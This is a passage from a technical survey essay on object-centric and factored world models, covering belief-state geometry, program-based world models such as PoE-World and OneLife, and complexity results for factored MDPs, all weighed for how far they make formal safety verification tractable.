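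$I[A; B \mid C]$ is conditional mutual information, or how much $A$ reveals about $B$ when $C$ is already known. Boyd and colleagues prove that the sum is zero exactly when $R$ can serve as the memory of a machine that turns $X$ into $Y$. Their algorithm looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that passes this test with all other observables as inputs. It also checks that the remaining memory is enough to generate the remaining observables. It then splits off the group as a module and repeats the search on the rest.

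An imagined solar-powered Mars rover illustrates the procedure. Camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so the procedure separates navigation first. The battery and the internal temperature form a single module because the heater needs power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. The weather, which no command affects, forms another. For a daytime mission whose only goal is to reach a waypoint, an engineer can then discard everything except navigation. Similarly, in the scene of ten objects in five pairs, a verifier could check object 1 by looking only at its own pair.

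When the memory variables are not available, Boyd and colleagues use a second quantity, acausality, which needs only the observable sequences:

$$AC[X \Rightarrow Y] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} I\big[Y_{0:t}\,;\; X_{t:\infty} \,\big|\, X_{0:t}\big].$$

This quantity is above zero when past outputs help predict future inputs beyond what past inputs already reveal. For example, the rover's past battery voltages add nothing to a prediction of tomorrow's sunlight if all the past sunlight is known, so sunlight can be the input and voltage the output. The reverse assignment fails the test, because a bright morning helps predict the afternoon's voltage even when all the voltage so far is known.

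The method has substantial limits, most of which Boyd and colleagues state. Several groups can tie for smallest, so the same model may have more than one decomposition. Both quantities require statistics over long histories, which can make them intractable to compute. Estimating them from finite data also requires a statistical test to distinguish a true zero from noise. The paper contains no experiments on trained models.

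For scenes of objects, the method's most important restriction is that it covers only feedforward networks, in which influence never returns to its source. Two mugs that can push each other break this condition, so the algorithm would have to put them in one module, like the battery and the heater. On a crowded table where any two mugs might collide, it could return the whole table as a single module.

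### Agents that influence one another

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, remove that restriction for the belief argument. They consider two agents, each with its own memory, where each agent's actions are the other's observations. One agent acts first in each round, and the data record the actions of both. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the matrix for each pair of actions splits into a tensor product:

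$$\hat V^{(xy)} = \hat T^{(y \mid x)} \otimes \hat{\mathcal U}^{(x \mid y)}.$$

Each agent continually affects the other, but only through recorded actions, so the condition from Shai and colleagues holds and a product belief stays a product. One of the agents must also remember an action it has chosen but not yet revealed, which enlarges its memory. If each agent otherwise has three memory states and this agent has three possible actions, the separate beliefs need $2 + 8 = 10$ dimensions and the joint belief needs 26.

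They also prove that any joint process of two sequences can be written as two agents in feedback. But the theorem puts no limit on the size of the agents' memories, so it doesn't guarantee that the decomposition saves anything. One process may also have several decompositions, and it is an open question which one a transformer would adopt.

In transformers trained on such data, a linear map recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). Ehrlich and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not done. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence. If the network uses that part to make predictions, its output should move to what an ideal predictor would give for the new combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of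 the gap between the unedited output and that target. This is the strongest evidence so far that networks use such factors to make predictions, although the edits did not work well for every process they tried.

To measure how the number of dimensions grows with the number of agents, they trained transformers on a game of telephone in which each of $N$ agents passes its output to the next. The factored belief has $8N$ dimensions, while the joint belief has $9^N - 1$. With five agents, that is 40 against 59,048. These counts are upper limits, and the activations vary in fewer directions. With three, four and five agents, the joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 principal components to cover 95% of the variance. The factored beliefs needed far fewer, and the transformers' activations came within one component of that smaller number.

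The saving can disappear when part of the interaction is hidden. If the data omit one agent's actions $x$, the matrix for each remaining observation becomes a sum:

$$\hat W^{(y)} = \sum_x \hat T^{(y \mid x)} \otimes \hat{\mathcal U}^{(x \mid y)}.$$

A sum of tensor products is usually not a tensor product, so the beliefs become correlated. Ehrlich and colleagues call this coarse-graining. In their test processes, it raised the dimension of the exact belief from 8 to about 22. With everything visible, the trained transformers used an average of 16 components, about twice the exact belief's 8 dimensions. Coarse-graining raised that average to 27, and the number rose in all ten comparisons.

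Observing less can make the belief more complicated. If the actions that connected two agents are missing, a predictor has to consider every action that might have occurred, and each possibility has different consequences for both agents. A world model that learns from camera images usually has this problem, because objects hide one another and some of what matters is out of frame. The additive saving is therefore least secure when the model is uncertain about hidden interactions, which a safety proof can hardly ignore.

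### From small beliefs to small abstractions

These savings reduce only the dimension of the belief. Five three-state machines have 243 joint states, whether a network stores its uncertainty about them in 10 dimensions or 242. (In the experiment by Shai and colleagues, 243 is the dimension of the joint latent space, since two of the processes have no finite set of hidden states to count.) A verifier could instead build its abstraction by dividing the belief space into cells, which is far easier with 10 dimensions than with 242. But ten cells per dimension would still give $10^{10}$ cells, and each further three-state factor would add two dimensions and so multiply that number by 100.

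The evidence also comes from small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, with no images or physical objects. Both groups used their knowledge of the true factors to find the subspaces, and both leave finding them without this knowledge to future work. For now, the claim that people can recover the factors after training rests mostly on cases where they already knew the factors.

Training on next-token prediction also does not guarantee that a network holds a compact belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer's attention can look up any past token, so training does not push the network to summarise the past at every step. They add a second objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its present one and the next token. They prove that if training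 satisfies both objectives perfectly, the hidden state is a belief state. Latent world models already train on a similar objective, so they may be better candidates for belief states than ordinary language models. However, the theorem does not imply that these beliefs will be factored.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides some evidence from Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose pretrained language model. It reports that linear maps could recover the belief states of 40 hidden Markov models from the model's activations as it processed sequences from them. The model's outputs, however, matched those of a simpler predictor that uses less of the past. A belief can therefore be present in the activations without fully determining the predictions, which is why the patching result matters. This also leaves open whether such a model keeps its beliefs about several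 processes separate.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite, that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, as if it had learned addition separately for apples and for bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity is represented once and independent things stay separate.

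Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture is generated by a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the activity of every hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture. They took a network that had evolved to draw a skull, then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to draw the same skull.

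The two outputs look identical, but the networks' internal structures are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth while the rest still looks like a proper skull. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the output layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

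Shai and colleagues found their factors along directions that combine many neurons, so a network can look disordered neuron by neuron and still be factored. Kumar and colleagues could therefore have missed factors by looking at individual neurons, but they anticipated this objection and, for the skull, answered it well. They examined the activations along principal components and also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, unlike the copy.

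It is less clear how far the skull result generalises. The network trained to copy the skull learned one fixed picture, which gradient descent could match without using the symmetry. The transformers of Shai and colleagues learned from many different sequences, and tracking the factors was the way to predict them well. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy domain and leave open whether more data would unify the representation or only produce more fragments.

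Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is suggestive. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a sequence, but it failed all three times when the task used words instead. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. The older GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes that mistake, but Kumar and colleagues argue that better behaviour might conceal the same fractured mechanisms, as in the skull example. They may be right, but then behaviour alone cannot refute the hypothesis, and testing it requires examining the mechanisms.

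*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that we should generally expect fracture, because unified factored solutions are rare among the networks that solve a given problem. But product beliefs are also rare among joint beliefs, and the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied moved towards them within a few hundred steps. So rarity alone doesn't imply fracture, since training may strongly favour some rare solutions.

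*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) takes the middle position that fragmentation is the default but unification can occur under the right conditions. Freeborn argues that training usually finds patchwork solutions first, and that there is little pressure to replace them once the predictions are good enough. In the noise test, by contrast, the factored form appeared first and the more complicated one later. That test used data built from exact factors with added noise, which is probably about as favourable to factoring as data can be.

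Recent work suggests that designers can push training towards more regular representations without building in slots. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the main one, and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97. An ordinary transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve unseen ones, a delay known as grokking. With the extra objective, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps as one that used only weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Ordinary training did eventually find a regular solution here, but for tens of thousands of steps the training error did not show whether it had. Being easy to compress is a looser requirement than being factored, so the result only indirectly supports the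 idea that training can be made to produce separate components.

The two hypotheses can also both be true of the same network, because Shai and colleagues studied how a network stores information, while Kumar and colleagues were mostly concerned with how it computes. Kumar and colleagues discuss a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its activations encode the state of the board, but later analysis found that it updates the board with a large collection of narrow rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. Someone could read the board from this network and still find no short description of how a square changes. A verifier needs that description as well, because small transition tables depend on each component having a simple rule with few inputs. The experiments on factored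 beliefs give good reason to think that networks can store components separately, but they provide much less evidence about whether the rules for updating them are simple.

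## The case for naming the objects explicitly: segmenters and program models

With slots or emergent factors, training determines what each component of the latent state holds, and a verifier then has to work out what that is. Some researchers would avoid this problem by using a separate vision model to find the objects and a readable program to describe how they move and affect one another. The state is then a list with entries like "mug, column 40, row 12, moving left", and nobody has to interpret a learned vector.

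### Segment first

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has put too much effort into making networks separate objects inside their representations, because segmentation models now separate them better in the image itself. One of their tests uses Movi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 realistic scanned objects each. They report two scores out of 100. FG-ARI measures how well the masks separate the pixels of different objects, ignoring the background. mBO is the average overlap between each true object and the mask that fits it best. HQES, a segmenter trained on 151,000 images, scored 87.2 on FG-ARI and 63.8 on mBO. The strongest slot model, FT-Dinosaur, scored 71.1 and 29.9, even though it was fine-tuned on Movi-E's training scenes and HQES was not trained on them.

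HQES was trained on labelled masks, while slot models have to discover objects without labels, so the comparison between them was not equal. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to avoid labels when they are available, and there is even less reason to avoid them in verification. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) also uses provided masks, on the grounds that no model has yet learned from scratch both to divide natural images into objects and to represent those objects.

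Rubinstein and colleagues use the masks to build object representations with a simple method they call OCCAM. For each mask, they paint the rest of the image grey, crop it to the object, enlarge the crop to full size and pass it through an ordinary image encoder. They tested OCCAM on classifying images with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds photographed on land. For this task, OCCAM picks the mask most likely to show the main object and classifies only that crop. On the hardest group of bird images, accuracy rose from 83.6% with the plain encoder to 92.1% with FT-Dinosaur masks and 96.0% with HQES masks.

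These gains depended on knowing the correct label, because the method picked the mask that gave that label the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues present this version as a test of the representations, not as a practical classifier. When they chose the mask without the label, the HQES figure was 86.8%. On another test, ImageNet-9, accuracy fell to 88.6%, below the encoder's 91.9% without masks.

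A world model would keep every object, so the difficulty of choosing one matters less. Encoding each crop separately helps with verification, because the mug's pixels can't influence the bowl's vector unless the mask is wrong. Slots don't guarantee this. But cropping and enlarging remove an object's position and apparent size, so a world model would have to recover these from the mask. It would also need to match masks across frames and model how objects change. OCCAM works on single images and does neither.

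### PoE-World: many small programs

The best-known proposal for the dynamics is PoE-World, a "product of programmatic experts" in which each expert is a short Python program that predicts part of one object's change. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed it because earlier systems such as WorldCoder asked a language model for one program that described the whole environment, and searching for such a program became impractical beyond simple grid worlds.

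Learning starts from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, already converted into lists of objects with positions and velocities. A language model (GPT-4o) receives a few consecutive frames as text and proposes causes for the changes in them, for example that touching a ladder sets the player's vertical velocity to −4. It then turns each proposed cause into a program. One program for Montezuma's Revenge sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 if the player is standing on a conveyor belt and the action is to do nothing.

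Each program is deterministic, but the system converts its output into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else. If a program doesn't set a feature, or its condition is not met, its distribution for that feature is uniform. The system multiplies the distributions together, with a fitted weight $\theta_i$ as the exponent of program $i$:

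$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \prod_f \frac{1}{Z_f} \prod_i p_i(o^f_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)^{\theta_i}, \qquad Z_f = \sum_v \prod_i p_i(v \mid h_t, a_t)^{\theta_i}.$$

Here $f$ runs over the features of all the objects, and $Z_f$ makes the probabilities for each feature sum to one. Suppose a player on a platform presses the jump button, and only the vertical velocities −6, 0 and 2 are possible. A jumping program assigns a probability of 0.8 to −6 and 0.1 to each of the others. A standing program assigns 0.8 to a velocity of 0 and 0.1 to each of the others. If their weights are 2 and 1, the products are 0.064, 0.008 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives 88%, 11% and 1%. Adding a uniform program would multiply all three products by the same number, so these percentages would stay the same.

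An optimiser chooses the weights that make the observed frames most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The system then deletes any program whose weight is below 0.01. When the agent sees something new, the system writes more programs and refits the weights.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must cross a room full of hazards and collect a key before it scores. The agent that planned with PoE-World scored 100 after at most 3,000 steps of its own play, although its demonstration had never scored. WorldCoder scored nothing, and neither did PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, after 20 million steps. The PoE-World agent also scored 100 on a rearranged level for which it had no demonstration. Its result was weaker in Pong, where it lost by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder. PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

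The model behind these scores correctly predicted the whole next observation for only 31% of frames from random play in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. The planner could still succeed because it replanned when the game diverged from its plan, but it reached the key in only five of nine attempts.

### OneLife: laws with a stated scope

Khan and colleagues try to make each program's scope narrower and more explicit. Their system, OneLife, which Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, introduced in October 2025, writes the world model as a set of laws. A law has a precondition, which determines whether it applies, and an effect, which gives a distribution for the few variables that it changes. For a variable $x$, only the laws in $I_x(s,a)$ enter the product, meaning those whose preconditions hold and whose effects include $x$:

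$$p(x' = v \mid s, a) \propto \prod_{i \in I_x(s,a)} \phi_i(v \mid s, a)^{\theta_i}.$$

If the player steps right while a zombie steps left, one law predicts the player's position and another the zombie's. This transition changes only the weights of those two laws, not the weight of a law about the player's inventory.

Khan and colleagues tested OneLife in Crafter-OO, their rewrite of a survival game with random events, crafting and combat. OneLife learned from a single episode without rewards or goals. It then ranked 7 to 11 candidates for the next state, of which one was true and the rest broke the game's rules. It put the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the same candidate laws were weighted by PoE-World's method and 8.5% for random guessing. OneLife did better on 16 of 23 scenarios. It also picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one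 of them, the better plan was to craft a sword before fighting zombies instead of attacking at once.

OneLife attributes the improvement to leaving irrelevant programs out of the calculation. That can't be the full explanation, because a program that predicts an exactly uniform distribution affects neither the combined prediction nor the fitting of the weights. Using no fitted weights gave 13.0%, which is also better than PoE-World's fitting, so something else in the baseline's fitting procedure probably hurt it. The more important figure for a verifier is that OneLife failed to rank the true state first in about four cases out of five, even though its laws are readable.

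### Reading the coupling graph from a rule

What the laws do offer is a coupling graph that a person or a program can read. The parents of a variable are all the variables that appear in the preconditions or effects of the laws that predict it. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, give a small example based on a puzzle game in which a player changes the shape of a key by stepping on a tile called a rotator:

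$$\text{shape}'(k) = \begin{cases} \text{rotate}(\text{shape}(k)) & \text{if a player is on a rotator,} \\ \text{shape}(k) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The key's next shape depends on its current shape and the player's position. The rotator never moves, so it needs no arrow in the graph. The remaining two rules are that the player's next position depends on the current position, the action and the fixed walls, and that a door's next lock state depends on its current one and the key's shape.

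Suppose the player has 100 possible positions, the key four shapes and the lock two states, for 800 joint states. A verifier can check that the player never enters a forbidden cell by searching only the 100 positions, because no rule for the player's position refers to the key or the lock. Checking that the door stays locked requires all 800 states, because the lock depends on the key and the key depends on the player. In a slot model with a transformer, every slot can affect every other, so the verifier can't leave out a slot until someone proves that it doesn't influence the slots being checked.

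A short program can also represent a large table. The rule applies if *any* player is on a rotator, so adding a second player increases the key's input combinations from 400 to $100 \times 100 \times 4 = 40{,}000$ without lengthening the rule.

Readable inputs make some errors easier to find. Courtis and colleagues describe a record of ten attempts to move right, in which six succeeded and four did nothing. In a deterministic game, mixed results like these suggest that the rule lacks an input. Adding the input "is there a wall to the right?" completely separates the successful attempts from the ones that did nothing.

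But language models do not always write programs in this form. When Courtis and colleagues required the code to keep each object type's rules separate, it predicted unseen transitions less accurately than under any other arrangement they tried. The successful programs kept a separate record for each object but computed strongly coupled effects together in shared code, because these effects were hard to assign to one object. A verifier would need program analysis to recover the arrows from such code.

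### What the symbols leave out

PoE-World and OneLife both assume that something else has already turned the scene into symbols, so neither had to handle a real detector's mistakes. For PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues used OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory. They still had to repair its output by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games and their variants. For OneLife, Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter to make its full state available.

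In a kitchen, a proof about the rules would start from the detector's list of objects. If the detector misses a glass, a proof that the robot never knocks over a listed object doesn't cover that glass. Learned slots mix errors of perception and prediction in one network. Keeping the detector separate from the rules makes these errors easier to study, but any guarantee about the real scene still needs a bound on both. The HQES masks that outperformed slots on Movi-E had an average overlap of only 63.8 with the true objects, even on clean rendered images.

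The product of experts has drawbacks of its own. The probability of an event depends on all the programs that apply, their weights and the normaliser, so it cannot be read from any single program. PoE-World makes the normaliser easy to compute by assuming that all features are independent given the history. In the scene with ten objects of ten states each, this means ten sums of ten terms instead of one sum of $10^{10}$. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues also added hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player touching a rope without being centred on it. These constraints involve several features at once, so exact normalisation no longer splits into separate sums. Without the constraints, the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge instead of five.

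The noise added to each program gives every next state a nonzero probability unless a hard constraint excludes it. A verifier could therefore bound the probability that a glass falls but could rarely prove that it never falls. PoE-World's programs can also depend on the whole history, so a finite abstraction would need to record whatever parts of the past they use.

The variables are much easier to handle than slots. A finite abstraction needs variables with finitely many values, which PoE-World and OneLife provide because they cover only categorical distributions, a restriction that *CASSANDRA* (2026) criticises. An Atari screen measures 160 by 210 pixels, so an object has 33,600 possible positions, compared with about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ codes for one of STICA's slots. However, two objects still have more than a billion joint positions.

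### Successors that start from pixels

Work in 2026 has begun to close the gap between images and symbols, though mostly in games. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) can extract the fixed layout of an Atari game from screenshots, but it still gets the moving objects from OCAtari. It also returns to a single deterministic program. In Montezuma's Revenge, this program predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead for 48.7% of the planner's chosen actions, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. The language model that wrote the program also received a file describing the game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one program. Despite the better predictions, the planner reached five of eight subgoals with either model. PoE-World was more accurate on random play in the game Alien.

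The clearest progress is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must discover both the rules and the goal. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how efficiently the agent completes levels compared with people playing for the first time. All three systems below write their world model as a program during play and test it against their observations.

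| System | Language model | Score | Games completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's agent | GPT-5.5 | 58.1 | 15 |
| OPINE-World, by Courtis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | 20 |
| Twin, by Skoutnev and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3 | 23 |

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) established this approach in May, and *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya et al., 2026) reported the highest of these scores in August. The systems use different language models, so the table's scores reflect the language models as well as the methods. *Twin* also compares setups that use the same language model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 playing directly and 61.1 in an off-the-shelf coding harness (software that lets a model write and run code), and adding the world model raised the score to 93.3.

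Twin may not make a scored move until its program $\hat T$ reproduces every transition in its log $\mathcal D$:

$$\hat{T}(s, a) = s' \quad \text{for all } (s, a, s') \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The program's input and output are both complete grids, so the check fails if the program misreads an object and therefore predicts the wrong colour anywhere. Perception is thus part of the model being tested. But the program does not have to represent objects internally, so a verifier can no longer rely on an explicit list of them. OPINE-World keeps the list by writing a second program that extracts objects from the grid, and it revises both programs when a prediction fails.

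Neither check covers situations that the agent has not met, as both groups acknowledge. A program can reproduce thousands of transitions and still be wrong about the next one, and a safety proof mostly concerns states that nobody wants to visit to collect data. The grids are also much easier to read than camera images, since every cell has an exact colour and nothing is blurred or in shadow. Even on these grids, researchers disagree about how much perception matters. Skoutnev and colleagues say the main difficulty is working out the goal, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception governs performance. Twin and OPINE-World also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A robot in a kitchen faces an environment that is both random and continuous, and Courtis and colleagues say that either property would require substantial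 extensions.

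## The sceptical case: which costs still multiply, and what factored abstraction saves

Suppose one of these proposals works perfectly and gives a verifier ten correctly identified objects, a short rule for each and a sparse coupling graph. A sceptic can still object that only the description has become shorter, because the ten objects have the same $10^{10}$ joint states as before. A safety question is about those joint states, and its answer can depend on every object even when each object's rule involves only one neighbour.

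### Sparse rules, dense answers

Consider the probability that a system stays safe for $N$ steps. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, compute it backwards from the last step. Let $A$ be the set of safe states, and let $V_k(s)$ be the probability of staying in $A$ from step $k$ to step $N$, starting from state $s$. At the end, $V_N(s)$ is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. For a finite system, the earlier values follow from

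$$V_k(s) = \mathbf{1}_A(s)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V_{k+1}(s'),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is safe and 0 otherwise.

In the ring from the opening section, each object's next state depends on its own state and that of the next object round. If the only requirement is that object 1 avoid a forbidden state, $V_N$ depends on object 1 alone, so its table has ten entries. The table for $V_{N-1}$ has 100, because object 2 helps determine object 1's next state. One step further back, object 3 matters as well. Nine steps back from $V_N$, the table has $10^{10}$ entries, while the transition tables still have 10,000.

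$V_k$ is a value function, and planning researchers met this problem long before anyone trained a world model. They study Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent chooses actions, the next state depends on the present state and the action, and some states bring rewards. The value function gives the expected total reward from each state. A factored MDP represents the transitions with a dynamic Bayesian network that has small tables. Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, observe that the value function generally comes to depend, in an unstructured way, on every variable that influences a reward directly or indirectly.

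Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) warn in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* that this can happen even in trivial cases. Their running example is a network of computers, each either working or failed. In the ring version, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed. An administrator earns money for every working machine and can reboot one machine per step. Failures spread round the ring, so the future income from one machine depends on the condition of every machine.

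Choosing an action also couples the objects. Even if failures could not spread between machines, the best machine to reboot next would depend on which others were down. A robot with one arm and ten mugs must likewise consider the other mugs when choosing which to handle next.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the claim for logic circuits. They describe a broad class of decision processes whose transitions and rewards need only circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, where the longest chain of gates does not grow with the input. A constant-depth circuit for the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state, needs exponential size. The theorem does not rule out small circuits of greater depth. In experiments on simulated robots, they also fitted neural networks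 two layers deep and 32 units wide to all three functions. In every environment, the error was much larger for the Q-function than for the transitions or rewards. They had to use a learning algorithm's estimate of the optimal Q-function, so some of the difficulty may come from irregularities in that estimate.

### What the hardness theorems assume

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding a policy whose value is within a fixed constant of the best is EXP-hard for factored decision processes. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and some of them provably need more than polynomial time. So no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a policy for all factored decision processes. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

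The proof turns a Boolean circuit into a decision process. The state records one gate of the circuit, starting with the output gate, and each step moves to one of the gates that feed it. At an OR gate the agent chooses the next gate, and at an AND gate a coin flip determines it. An extra bit tracks NOT gates. The agent can guarantee reaching an input with value 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Because the state stores the gate's number in binary, a few variables can describe a circuit with exponentially many gates. No transition function in the construction has more than six arguments, so a sparse coupling graph does not prevent the blow-up.

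The theorem's rewards look artificial because they are so large that writing one out in full would take exponentially many digits. They turn a tiny difference in the probability of success into a large difference in reward. But the same construction shows, without any rewards, that it is EXP-hard to decide whether some policy succeeds with certainty, as many safety properties require.

This result is about choosing a policy. Clarke and colleagues discuss model checking, which means checking a system whose behaviour is already fixed. The claim that model checking has no polynomial-time solution still depends on the assumption that P and PSPACE differ.

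Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, ask whether every factored process has a compact good policy, even if that policy is hard to find. They prove that some processes have none, provided that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no limit on the effort of finding it. They describe the assumption as standard and widely believed.

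The processes are based on a game between Arthur, a verifier with limited computing power and a coin, and Merlin, a prover with unlimited power. Arthur's memory is the state, and Merlin's messages are the actions. The only reward comes when Arthur accepts Merlin's argument. Each bit of Arthur's memory depends on a few nearby bits, so the tables are small. If Merlin had a compact policy that came within even a polynomial factor of the best, a small circuit could simulate both players and solve problems in PSPACE that, by assumption, no small circuit can solve.

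| Task on a factored model | Worst case | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Check a system whose behaviour is fixed | No polynomial-time method | P differs from PSPACE |
| Find a policy within a constant of the best | No polynomial-time method | None |
| Write down a near-optimal policy | Some models have none of polynomial size | PSPACE is not contained in P/poly |
| Compute the optimal Q-function with a constant-depth circuit | Exponential size for some models | None |

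The hard cases in the two policy theorems are essentially computers encoded as decision processes. Objects in a household scene rarely behave like that, so I would not read the theorems as predictions about such scenes. But the theorems do rule out any efficient method that works on every sparse factored model, so an efficient verifier has to exploit some further property of the scene.

### Approximate answers with a checkable error

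Koller and Parr's own reply is that many value functions are close to factored even though they are not exactly so. They approximate the value function by a weighted sum

$$\hat V(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x),$$

in which each $h_j$ looks at only a few variables. For the ring of computers, one $h_j$ per machine and a constant would do. With ten machines, that makes eleven weights instead of 1,024 values.

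The choice of weights for fitting a value function matters a great deal, as Koller and Parr show with four states in a row. Moving left or right succeeds with probability 0.9, and the two middle states bring a reward. They start from the policy "always go right" and fit a parabola to its value function, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. The two left-hand states together get about 1% of the weight. The fit there is so poor that the leftmost state gets a higher value than its neighbour, and the improved policy becomes "always go left". By symmetry, the next round switches back, and the method alternates between two bad policies forever. With equal weights on all four states, it finds the best policy in two rounds. A world model's training loss also gives little weight to rare situations, which a safety proof has to cover.

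Guestrin and colleagues minimise the largest error over all states instead. This seems to require a constraint for every joint state, but they avoid listing them by using the fact that the error is a sum of local functions. To maximise $f(x_1, x_2) + g(x_2, x_3)$, for example, one can first find the best $x_1$ for each value of $x_2$, store the results in a small table and then forget about $x_1$:

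$$\max_{x_1,x_2,x_3}\big[f(x_1,x_2) + g(x_2,x_3)\big] = \max_{x_2,x_3}\Big[g(x_2,x_3) + \max_{x_1} f(x_1,x_2)\Big].$$

For a chain of ten objects with ten states each, this takes about 900 evaluations instead of $10^{10}$. If the local functions overlap heavily, the intermediate tables become large and the advantage disappears.

Guestrin and colleagues tested their algorithms on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. When their policy iteration converges, they can also bound how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one, from any starting state:

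$$\lVert V^* - V_{\hat\pi} \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest one-step error of the approximation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.38. This bound covers every joint state but can be computed without visiting them all, which makes it useful for verification. However, nothing ensures in advance that $\beta$ will be small. If the chosen $h_j$ fit the value function badly, the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

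### Correlated beliefs and fading errors

Uncertainty about hidden states causes a similar difficulty. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, describe a network with only a few arrows between its variables, which all start out independent. By the third time step, no independence remains among them, and an observation that depends on the hidden variables shortens this to two steps. Boyen and Koller expect a process's belief state to become fully correlated very early unless the process splits into completely separate parts. However, the factored beliefs discussed earlier avoid this when every influence passes through something visible.

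They propose to keep a product belief anyway and limit the resulting error. At each step, their method pushes the product belief through the exact transition model, updates it on the new observation, and then replaces the result with the product of the separate beliefs about each part. This replacement discards the new correlations and so adds some error $\varepsilon$, which could accumulate over many steps.

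Boyen and Koller prove that randomness in the process makes old errors fade. The speed depends on the mixing rate,

$$\mu = \min_{i,j} \sum_k \min\big[P(k \mid i),\, P(k \mid j)\big],$$

which is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. Take an object that switches between two positions with probability 0.1. From one position its next-state probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and from the other they are 0.1 and 0.9, so the overlap is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Each transition multiplies the distance between the true and approximate beliefs, measured by relative entropy, by at most $1-\mu$. The expected total error therefore never exceeds

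$$\varepsilon + (1-\mu)\varepsilon + (1-\mu)^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu},$$

or $5\varepsilon$ in this example, however long the process runs.

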